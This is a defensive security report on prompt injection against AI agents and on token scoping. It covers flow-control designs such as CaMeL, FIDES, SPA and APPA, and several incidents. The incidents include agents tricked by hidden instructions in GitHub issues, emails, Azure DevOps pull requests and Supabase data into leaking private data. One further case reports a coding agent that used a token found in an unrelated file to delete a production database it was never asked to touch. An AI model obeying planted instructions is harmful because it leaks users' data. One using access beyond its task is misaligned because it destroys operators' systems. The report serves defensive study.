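If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary also takes the lower of the two documents' trust levels, so it is untrusted if either document is.

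A language model complicates this step because nobody can precisely trace which parts of its input produced a given sentence. The system therefore assumes that everything in the conversation influenced whatever the model writes next, including its tool calls, so one untrusted message makes the next tool call untrusted too.

Before a call runs, ordinary code compares its labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

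- A consequential action may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- Data may go to a set of recipients only if all of them belong to R.

The second rule limits who can receive the data, but it doesn't stop a hostile message from influencing the agent. The first rule alone would let private data leave only when trusted content had led to the call, so the designers can reasonably treat the disclosure as intended.

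Some tools read and send data in a single call, so the system must also check the label that the call would produce. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it. Before the call, the conversation contains nothing confidential, so a check of its current label would allow the email.

### The mail assistant with two labels

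Suppose the mail assistant uses just two labels, "private" and "untrusted". Every message in the mailbox gets both, and the user's request gets neither. The policy has two rules:

- Private data may go only to the user and to people the user has named in the request.
- Untrusted data may fill the body of a message, but it may not determine whether the assistant sends one or who receives it.

The earlier request was to summarise the messages about the office move and send the summary to Alice. A planning model receives only this request and produces a plan to find the messages, have a second model summarise them and send the result to Alice. The second model reads the messages but has no tools. Its summary is private and untrusted because the messages are private and untrusted.

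The policy allows the assistant to send it. The user named Alice as the recipient, so she may receive private data, and no untrusted text influenced the decision to write to her. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the planning model never reads it, and the second model cannot forward anything.

The earlier request was to send the private floor plan to whoever Dana's message says is handling the repair. The second model finds an address in the message and returns it with the label "untrusted". The policy blocks the call because untrusted data would determine the recipient and the user has not named that person. It would block the call even if the address were genuine. If the user had typed the address into the request, the policy would have allowed the same call.

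Flow control therefore doesn't solve the problem when only the mail identifies the recipient. But it does identify the one value that needs confirming, so the assistant can ask the user about that address alone.

### CaMeL and FIDES

The division between a planning model and a second model without tools comes from the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a weakness that researchers at Google DeepMind found in the pattern. An attacker who can't change the plan may still be able to change a value that the plan uses, such as the address in Dana's message.

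*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) proposed CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, records which values each new value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. If the program tries to send a message to an address that came from an email, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

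CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, later ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

Some of the shortfall may come from the adaptation. CaMeL's planning model writes its program before it receives any tool's output, so it needs the output formats in advance, and AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL was reasonably useful only after the researchers added the formats, as CaMeL's designers had done.

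FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It gives its planning model each tool's result unless the result would make the conversation's label stricter. In that case, FIDES stores the result in a variable, which the model can use in later tool calls without receiving its contents.

Sometimes the planning model needs to know what a variable contains. If the user asks the assistant to create a calendar entry for any meeting request in the last three emails, the model has to find out whether there is one. Opening the emails itself would make the rest of the conversation untrusted, so FIDES lets it ask an isolated model that can answer only yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can allow actions based on such an answer, because a single bit is unlikely to carry a hostile instruction.

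The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, excluding cases the researchers considered misjudged, and the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
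| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look. AgentDojo doesn't label data as trusted or untrusted, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. In practice, people have to decide what to trust without knowing the attacks in advance.

Costa and colleagues stress that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent with the same kind of checks. Someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would probably compare it with an agent that has no checks. That agent completed about 84% of tasks, averaged equally over the four environments, while FIDES completed about 50%. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

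The designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen and found them about equally useful. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens that an undefended agent used. The FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it sent the planning model the whole history at every step.

### When labels spread too far

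The most serious practical objection is that labels only become stricter. Once an agent has read something untrusted, reading more can't make the conversation trusted again, and a long task may end with the agent unable to do anything important. For example, adding label checks to the ordinary agent lowered its Slack score from 93.3% to 20.0%. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026, and Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) lists the fact that labels only become stricter among the current limitations.

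*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) shows that hiding untrusted text from the planning model doesn't remove the problem. In SPA, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Ordinary code then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any tool call would break a rule. Labels also spread through decisions. If the plan is to pay an invoice only when an email confirms delivery, the payment depends on the email, even if the amount and the account come from trusted records. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, because its designers considered tracking decisions as well too restrictive for practical use.

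SPA keeps its labels between requests. A user might ask an agent to save the details of an invoice on Monday and to pay it on Tuesday. An ordinary agent may then treat the saved account number as trusted, even though it came from a stranger's document. SPA's planning model receives only a description of the saved data, and the account number is still labeled untrusted when the agent tries to use it.

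Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

| SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks, out of 949 |
|---|---|---|
| Without label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| With label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped all but four of the attacks. Adding label checks stopped those four but reduced the share of tasks completed by 24 percentage points. The checks rejected the plan in about 53% of runs, usually because it passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. On this benchmark, stopping four more attacks does not justify completing so many fewer tasks. The checks might be more worthwhile against attackers who replace account numbers and addresses instead of giving the agent new instructions. Girrens and Wang also say that their test barely covers attacks that lie dormant between requests.

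The designers of these systems have several replies, including FIDES's yes-or-no questions. Costa and colleagues also point to research on identifying which parts of a conversation influenced an answer and regenerating the answer from those parts alone, so that it gets a less restrictive label.

APPA goes furthest by offering the agent a way to continue after a refusal. Depending on the rule, the agent might complete a missing step, obtain approval for that exact call or have an approved program remove the sensitive data. It can also read untrusted material in a temporary copy of the conversation, which the system then discards. The copy may return only values of a fixed form, such as a number within a set range or one item from a list, so the untrusted text never enters the main conversation.

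Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models on two benchmarks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office workflows, agents with APPA completed 88–90% of tasks. Comparable agents without the restrictions completed 90.0–92.5%, but attacks on them succeeded in 30.0–39.5% of runs. On the other benchmark, AgentThreatBench, agents with APPA completed 64.2–76.7% of tasks.

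APPA's suggested remedies and temporary copies, which let the agent continue, account for much of its score on Bench-Corp. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the score fell from 88% to 35.0% when the researchers removed the remedies, and to 56.5% when they removed the copies. No attacks succeeded in either case.

APPA's results can't be compared directly with SPA's. Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because its tasks are short and leading models already resist its attacks, and they chose Bench-Corp partly because it tests recovery from refusals. APPA did far better on Bench-Corp than two versions of FIDES, but the team wrote the FIDES policies themselves, without several rules that the benchmark required. Still, the experiments suggest that flow control prevents little useful work when an organisation has planned what should happen after a refusal, and a great deal when a refusal ends the task.

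Each of these exits still requires some trust. An attacker who can't send the main agent an instruction may still be able to choose which permitted value it receives. If the agent asks whether an invoice is genuine, a single-bit answer, a false "yes", may be all the attacker needs. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge this and leave each organisation to decide when to treat such a value as trusted.

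### Who writes the labels and the rules

Somebody has to set policies for which data is private, which sources are trusted and what each tool may receive. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, lists this among the system's main limitations, along with the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users should have to think about such policies.

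Software can infer some labels. Costa and colleagues treat the sender and recipients of an email as its permitted readers, although one of them may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can authenticate many senders' addresses, which would let a system trust the address while distrusting the email's text.

Protection depends partly on how a system treats unlabelled data. In Microsoft's release, the output of an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a mail-reading tool gets no protection from hostile mail. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default. APPA marks unlabelled data as unknown and lets the agent work with it until a sensitive action depends on it. An approved program must then determine the label, or APPA blocks the action. APPA's default seems better because a missing label causes a visible refusal instead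 of an unnoticed leak.

A correct label can also disappear when data moves to another system. Wei and Xiong describe how a rule that a summary may go only to Alice can be reduced to a credential for sending mail, and then to a check that the credential is valid. The last service in the chain may have no information about Alice. Researchers are extending flow control to more of the places where agents work, including browsers (*SPIDES*, 2026) and command shells (*Flowsh*, 2026).

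### A wrong answer crosses no boundary

The last objection also applies to narrow tokens and argument checks. A hostile message can still change a date in the summary, even if the summary goes only to the user and Alice, as the policy allows. Costa and colleagues give a similar example of an email that tells the model to write an empty summary. They treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, and some of the AgentDojo attacks they reclassified as unsuccessful had altered text without changing the agent's plan. Meta likewise says that the Rule of Two does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer.

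Designers can extend the checks to the assistant's answers. FIDES can apply its policy before it replies, and SPA checks each item before showing it to the user and blanks out any that break a rule. But labels record where text came from, not whether it is true. Since almost everything in a mailbox comes from other people, a rule that kept untrusted text out of answers would also stop the assistant from summarising the mail.

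## Can a service recognise misuse when the permission is valid?

If a hostile message leads an agent to make a request that its token covers and its user is allowed to make, the service has no ground for refusing it. People who favour narrow tokens say the token was too wide, since the task didn't need that request. Their critics reply that no scope can restrict requests by their purpose. A developer's agent may open a private file to fix a bug or to leak the contents, and the service receives the same request either way.

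A service can recognise misuse of a valid permission in some cases but not others. It decides from the contents of a request (the token, action, resource and arguments) and from its own records, including the user's permissions. If a harmful request matches a legitimate one in all of these, the service has to treat them alike. Otherwise, somebody could write a rule that separates them, though people may still dispute whether anyone could have written it in time and how much useful work it would block.

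Four public cases from 2025 and 2026 test the two positions. In three, security researchers demonstrated attacks on products from GitHub and Microsoft. In the fourth, attackers used Meta's support assistant to get into real people's Instagram accounts.

### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub stores code in public and private repositories, and its MCP server lets an agent work in them for a user. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that an attacker could take control of such an agent by posting an instruction in an issue (a bug report or request that other users can read). The agent read the issue, followed the instruction and leaked data from the user's private repositories.

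The agent was using the user's own authority. Under GitHub's setup instructions, a developer connects the server through OAuth or by creating a personal access token and pasting it in. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach private data because the server works on the user's account. In the demonstration, the user had one public and one private repository, and the agent could access both. The attacker could not open the private repository directly but reached it through the agent, so this was a confused deputy attack.

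Invariant Labs called its finding a critical vulnerability in the GitHub integration, but the server's code had no bug. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs describe the problem as architectural in DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. GitHub could not simply patch it, because the server was working as designed when it passed on requests that the user was entitled to make.

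An agent that sorts public issues seldom needs access to private code. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, whatever the issue contained.

This remedy fails for some tasks. Suppose a customer reports a bug in a public repository, and the faulty code depends on a private library. An agent needs to read both to fix the bug, so any token that lets it do the work would also let it leak the private code. A rule on data flow would still help, because it could let the agent read the library but stop it from sending the contents to anyone without access to it. The agent could then write a fix, although a person might have to check it before the agent published it.

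Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say that developers can avoid the attack by checking and approving what the agent does, but they suspect that many choose to "always allow" a tool. The surveys and experiments on approval support this. An approval prompt would have been more likely to alert the user here than with an obscure shell command, because it could have shown the name of a private repository when the user expected work on a public one.

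The server now detects the scopes of one older kind of personal access token and hides the tools that those scopes don't cover (GitHub, 2026). This prevents calls that GitHub would have refused anyway. If a token covers both repositories, the tool for reading them stays visible and the agent can still use it on either one.

Models have also changed since the demonstration, which used Anthropic's Claude Desktop application. In the July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, the newest Claude models followed almost no hidden instructions, so this attack might well fail against them today. That would be a reason to worry less about how often such leaks happen, but it would not help GitHub recognise one.

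### An outsider's email and a company's files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* says this can include email, Teams chats, and documents stored in OneDrive and SharePoint. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing a hidden instruction. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could disclose other data from its context to the outsider.

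*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. In this attack, the model puts private data into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. The usual version requires the victim to click on a link, but EchoLeak did not.

The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. The score reflects what an attacker could have done, and the article reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously.

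Copilot acted with the employee's permissions, and the employee was allowed to read everything it retrieved, so a permission check would have correctly allowed each retrieval. TechRepublic's statement that EchoLeak "circumvents" Copilot's permission model is therefore a little misleading. Aim Labs objected that an email from a stranger "should not be able to relate to privileged data". Enforcing that would take a rule about which data may influence or mix with other data, and user permissions don't contain such rules. The researchers called the problem an "LLM scope violation", although Copilot didn't exceed any OAuth scope in the ordinary sense.

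A narrower token is much less attractive here than in the GitHub case, because people use Copilot to search all their work at once and can't say in advance which document holds the answer. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* lists two Microsoft controls, one that stops Copilot from processing external email and one that keeps it away from email with sensitivity labels, and says both may make Copilot less useful. The first control would have kept the hostile email away from the model, but a company that used it would have left its sales staff unable to ask Copilot about customers' emails.

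An approval prompt or a check on tool calls would probably have missed the leak too. Retrieving documents is Copilot's normal work, and the data left through a web address in the model's output, not through a tool for sending mail. Even a policy that listed every tool and every permitted recipient would have had no tool call to block. Flow control could have stopped the leak, but only if its designers had counted links and images as ways of sending data out. They would have needed a rule that an answer containing private data may not make the user's program contact an address outside the company.

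Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about a month before the public disclosure, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Customers had nothing to install. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, shows that Microsoft filed it under a long-established injection category, which covers software that fails to neutralise special elements in output before another component uses it.

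That classification suits the conventional flaws in the attack better than the prompt injection. SOC Prime describes EchoLeak as a combination of the two, with the conventional flaws including a way around the browser rules that restrict which sites a page may contact. A vendor can find and fix such a flaw, which closes one route for the data to leave. But the model may still follow instructions in the next hostile email, and data can leak again if another route is open.

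### A code review that reached another project

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for managing software projects. A company may keep many projects there and give each employee access to some of them. Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps lets a coding agent work in every project the agent's user can open.

*Invisible Ink* (2026) describes a demonstration attack on it that the security company Manifold Security published on 21 July 2026. The attacker needed access to only one project. They submitted a pull request there, which is a proposed change to the code, and hid an instruction in its description. Human reviewers could not see the instruction on the page, but the server passed it to the agent.

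*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes what happened when a reviewer asked an agent to assess an attacker's pull request. The agent used a pipeline (an automated series of steps for building or testing software) in a second project, which the attacker could not open. It then read confidential pages from that project's wiki and posted them as a reply on the pull request. The reviewer had permission to do all of this, so the activity appeared authorised.

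Underhill reports a successful demonstration and no victims. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible in July 2026, fourteen months after the GitHub disclosure, but not that it usually worked, because he gives no success rate.

Microsoft had already built a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from instructions. The server applied it to pipelines and wiki pages but not to pull request descriptions. Manifold's researchers acknowledge that spotlighting makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. Marking the descriptions too would be a sensible fix, but whether an attack succeeded would still depend on the model.

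Microsoft acknowledged the report and assessed how serious the problem was. Underhill, writing the day after the disclosure, mentions no completed fix. On 5 August, Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a Microsoft-hosted version. The release is not evidence that Microsoft has fixed the problem, and anyone who relies on the server should confirm that separately.

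Of the four cases, this one gives the most support to those who blame wide scopes. The reviewer asked the agent to assess one pull request, which belongs to one project, so software could have worked out the right limit from the request alone, before the agent read the description. A token for that project, or a policy blocking calls to any other, would have prevented the leak with little inconvenience to the reviewer. Some reviews need to consult a shared library in another project, and for those the agent could ask for approval. Underhill recommends human approval for cross-project access, although he notes that some companies start agents' reviews automatically, in which case nobody may be there to answer.

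Azure DevOps holds the permissions for both projects, so it could in principle detect the misuse itself. It could flag an account that opens a confidential page in one project and, moments later, posts similar text where people without access to that page can read it. Underhill's advice that companies monitor agents for unusual cross-project behaviour is a looser version of this check. But employees also quote one project in another for good reasons, and a model can reword what it has read, so the check would raise false alarms and miss some leaks. It would be more useful for finding a leak quickly than for preventing one.

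### Instagram's recovery assistant

Meta's High Touch Support is an AI-assisted tool that helps people who are locked out of their Instagram accounts. A person can ask it to send a password reset link to their email address. In 2026 attackers got it to send reset links for other people's accounts to their own email addresses.

The attackers were the assistant's users and made their requests directly. This was not prompt injection, because they did not hide instructions in a document or message for the assistant to find. The case is relevant here because the assistant had the authority to start a password reset and used it for people who had no right to the account.

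Press reports differ on what the attackers asked for. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* says that they had the chatbot link a new email address to the victim's account. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, says that they used a bug to trick the chatbot into sending them a verification code. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, says that the system did not properly verify that the email address in the request matched the one on the account. When the two differed, the system sent the reset link to the new address instead of rejecting the request.

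Meta attributes this to a bug in "a separate code path" and maintains that the tool worked as intended. The explanation is specific, Meta gave it in a formal notice to a regulator, and it fits the reports that the attackers succeeded just by asking, though Meta has an interest in describing its product that way. If the missing check was in ordinary code, making the model harder to persuade would have been the wrong remedy, because a plain web form connected to the same code could have sent the same links.

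Resetting the password was enough to get into an account unless its owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. A reset did not bypass this check because the support system had no power to waive it.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225. Whittaker reports this as "at least" 20,225, but Meta's letter to Nebraska suggests the figure may be a maximum. Meta counted 37 users in Nebraska whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who lacked two-factor authentication and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls 37 an upper bound because the real owners may have done some of the resets themselves. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, 20,225 is also an upper bound, and the accounts are best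 described as potentially compromised.

The attacks began on 17 April, and Meta discovered them on 31 May, more than six weeks later. Intruders could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, although Meta said it did not know what information, if any, they had taken. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, says intruders may also have entered connected Facebook and Threads accounts. SecurityWeek lists the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora among the reported victims, and says attackers reportedly sold many high-profile accounts.

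On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta turned the tool off and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It then made the owners of affected accounts verify their identities and choose new passwords. In its letter of 5 June, Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. In the notice a week later, it told users that it had fixed the bug.

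A narrower scope would not have helped, because an assistant that recovers accounts must be able to send reset links and can't know in advance which accounts people will be locked out of. The harmful requests used the right action on the right kind of resource. Only one argument, the email address, was wrong, and Meta already had the information that showed this.

Most of the other controls would have failed for a different reason. They are meant to stop a stranger's text from overriding the user, but here the attacker was the user. An approval prompt would have gone to the attacker. The action matched the user's request, so a second model comparing the two would not have flagged it. Flow control usually treats the user's request as trusted, so it would have accepted the address. These controls could have worked only if Meta had treated the person in the chat as unidentified until they proved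 who they were. Checking the registered address was one way to do that.

### The four cases against the controls

Nobody has rerun these attacks with each control in place, so the table entries marked "inferred" are judgements based on how the control works and how the attack unfolded. The other entries are based on what the researchers, the companies or the press reported or recommended. Only the entry for Meta's address check describes a fix that the company says it has made.

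| Control | GitHub MCP server | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Azure DevOps MCP server | Meta's support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Yes, with a token for the public repository only (inferred) | Yes, by excluding outside email, but Copilot becomes less useful | Yes, with a token for one project (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Checks on each task and argument | Yes, unless the task needs private code (inferred) | Only if they cover web addresses in answers (inferred) | Yes, unless the review needs another project (inferred) | Yes, by comparing the address with the account's record |
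| Approval by the user | Yes, if the user reads the prompt | Probably not (inferred) | Recommended for cross-project access, but depends on the reviewer | No, because the user was the attacker (inferred) |
| Review by a second model | Probably (inferred) | Only if it reviews answers as well as tool calls (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Control of data flows | Yes (inferred) | Yes, if links and images count as sending data (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No, if the user's request counts as trusted (inferred) |

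The table slightly favours argument checks, because they are the only control with a plausible answer in every column. The entries for GitHub and Azure DevOps are nearly the same, and in both cases a simpler measure, a token limited to one repository or one project, would have been enough. The defenders of narrow tokens therefore have the stronger case on those two products, but their critics do better on Copilot, where the access that makes it useful is almost the same as the access that makes it dangerous.

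Meta's case fits neither position well. As the critics would expect, the permission to send reset links was no wider than the job required. But the service could have detected the misuse by comparing two email addresses, without any information about the attacker's purpose. When a service has information that distinguishes legitimate requests from illegitimate ones, it should check that information itself on every request, whether it comes from a person, a web form or an agent.

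None of the four cases involves the critics' hardest problem, in which the task permits the harmful action and nothing in the request or the service's records distinguishes it from a legitimate one. Examples would be an agent that steers its user to the wrong hotel or gives bad code a favourable review. The absence of such cases here is weak evidence that this kind of misuse is rare. A private file that appears in public is easy to notice and demonstrate, but a bad recommendation may look like an ordinary mistake by the model, and the service and the user may never have a reason to investigate it.

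## Are tokens and permissions deployed as narrowly as designed?

A token limited to one repository or one project would probably have prevented the GitHub and Azure DevOps attacks, but the users in those demonstrations had given their agents much wider access. Some people conclude from such failures that token controls work but developers seldom apply them. Others conclude that a control is inadequate if it depends on thousands of developers each making a careful choice, even if it works well when they do.

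Much of this disagreement depends on what the person who set up the access could have chosen. That person is mainly at fault if the service offered a narrow token and made it easy to find, but the design is mainly at fault if the service offered only broad tokens or made them much easier to get than narrow ones.

### How many servers require a token at all

The most informative measurement covers remote MCP servers, which agents reach over the internet. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 28,715 candidates using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected devices and services. They sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were real MCP servers.

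| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Any program that can reach a server in the first row can use its tools. Token scope, audience and expiry don't limit this access because the server doesn't require a token.

Most of these open servers may be harmless. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one belonged to a company that had meant its customer database for internal use and had left out authentication by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers don't say how many servers they examined, so readers can't estimate from this how many others expose real data.

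The 40.55% covers only public servers that the two search engines had indexed. It excludes servers on users' own machines, behind firewalls and on private networks, where a careful organisation would put anything sensitive. Each server also counts equally, whether it is a student's abandoned experiment or has a million users.

Later counts suggest a larger population of servers that changes quickly. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys only began looking for them on 24 April, so much of the increase may be services that were already online but hadn't yet been found. Of the first 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool, and 687 appeared to offer control of the underlying system, such as running commands. Censys did not try any of the tools, so we don't know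 how many would have worked for a stranger. It thinks one of the most alarming servers was probably a decoy or a test with made-up data.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 640 servers in July 2026, tested 414 and found that 91.8% of those did not use OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, not 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. Padilla's sample is much smaller, though, and servers that an outsider can test are probably more open than the rest.

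Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one July scan, and 41.6% of them had disappeared about three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers quickly and without a security review. Many of the servers may also have been short-lived experiments, in which case their missing authentication matters less.

### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well developers had implemented OAuth. Their method needed servers that let new programs register themselves automatically (dynamic client registration), and 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised this feature. They removed duplicates, servers that didn't work properly and 316 with strict corporate access controls, which left 119.

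All 119 had at least one flaw. The researchers confirmed 325 flaws in total, although their counts by type add up to 335. They obtained nine CVEs (public catalogue numbers for security flaws), seven of them for weak checks on registration.

| Category of flaw | General problem | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | Too few checks on programs that register themselves | 115 (96.6%) |
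| Open client environments | Missing protections for programs on users' devices, which can't reliably keep a secret | 102 (85.7%) |
| Common OAuth misconfigurations | Mistakes also found outside MCP | 34 (28.6%) |
| Delegated authorisation | Protections that don't carry over when the server connects to another service | 18 (15.1%) |

Many of these flaws could let an attacker take over someone else's account, though the attacker would usually have to lure the account's owner into taking part in a login. The researchers used their own accounts and did not access anyone else's data.

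The finding that every server had a flaw applies to only about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study. The researchers required automatic registration, the feature with the most flaws, and probably lost some of the best-protected servers when they left out those with strict corporate controls. The same registration flaw appeared on 114 of the 119 servers, so the result depends heavily on one common mistake. Still, these developers may not be unusually careless. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary OAuth providers, in which 97 of 100 left at least one threat unaddressed.

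The study did not measure how much access the tokens gave. The flaws it found mostly concern who can obtain a token, and a server with none of them could still issue tokens that give far more access than any task needs.

Zhou and colleagues blame both the developers and the specification. MCP went from no required authentication to a fairly complete OAuth framework in about a year, and many developers seem to have built only what they needed to make connections work. The researchers suspect that developers chose automatic registration because it was convenient and ready-made OAuth software included it. They also want some of the specification's recommendations to become requirements.

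### A token for domains that could delete a database

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations and payments. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live production database its customers depended on. The AI Incident Database's page *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. To fix this, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

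The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the volume that held the production database and its backups. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

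Railway later recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to Abdelwahab's article for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in its interface. The permanent loss was much smaller than it seemed when Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, but the recovery came too late for that Saturday's customers.

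Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to reconsider how customers create tokens, because the easiest way to create one had given this token more access than the work required. Tom's Hardware reported that it had not seen Cursor or Anthropic address their part in the deletion.

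Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment within a project, and that the token in this case covered the whole account.

If Abdelwahab is right, Crane overstated the problem. But the limits Abdelwahab lists for these tokens all concern where a token works, and none separates permission to manage domains from permission to delete data. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token that could manage them would apparently have had to cover production, including its database. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but designed that option for other companies' applications. PocketOS could have had a narrower token, but perhaps not one narrow enough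 to prevent the deletion.

The agent made this mistake without any prompt injection. A token that covered only domains would have stopped the deletion, just as it would have stopped one caused by an attack.

The case also shows that an agent can get authority from tokens nobody meant it to use. The agent could read the file containing the token, so it could do anything the token allowed. A check on the tools PocketOS intended for the agent might not have helped either, because the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API.

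According to Crane, the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Afterwards the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted. Crane concludes that services have to enforce such limits themselves.

### When per-user rules don't apply to the agent

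A service can restrict what each user may see and still let an agent connect with privileges that override those restrictions. Supabase, a database provider for software developers, faced this problem in 2025. Its databases support Row Level Security, which lets a developer decide which rows of a table each user can read.

The security company General Analysis showed that an outsider could hide an instruction in text stored in a Supabase database. When a developer's agent read the text, it copied private data to a place where the outsider could read it. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that its MCP server does not bypass the database's rules, which "remain fully enforced". It also says that the server may run with higher privileges, and did so in this case. Both statements can be true, because a database can enforce rules on ordinary users while exempting an administrator,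 but the rules do not protect data from an agent that is exempt from them.

Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It already let developers restrict the server to reading, to one project or to certain groups of tools, but it acknowledged that prompt injection remained the main concern even in read-only mode. Supabase had also added warnings to query results to discourage models from following instructions in them. This reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

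Supabase's main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, and to use test data or anonymised copies instead. That would prevent the leak, but it rules out any agent that must answer questions about current orders or customers. Supabase conceded that many people who build software alone with AI tools work directly on their production database, so the people most at risk may be the least likely to follow the advice. It also planned more precise tokens, with permissions for particular tools and data.

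### Stolen tokens

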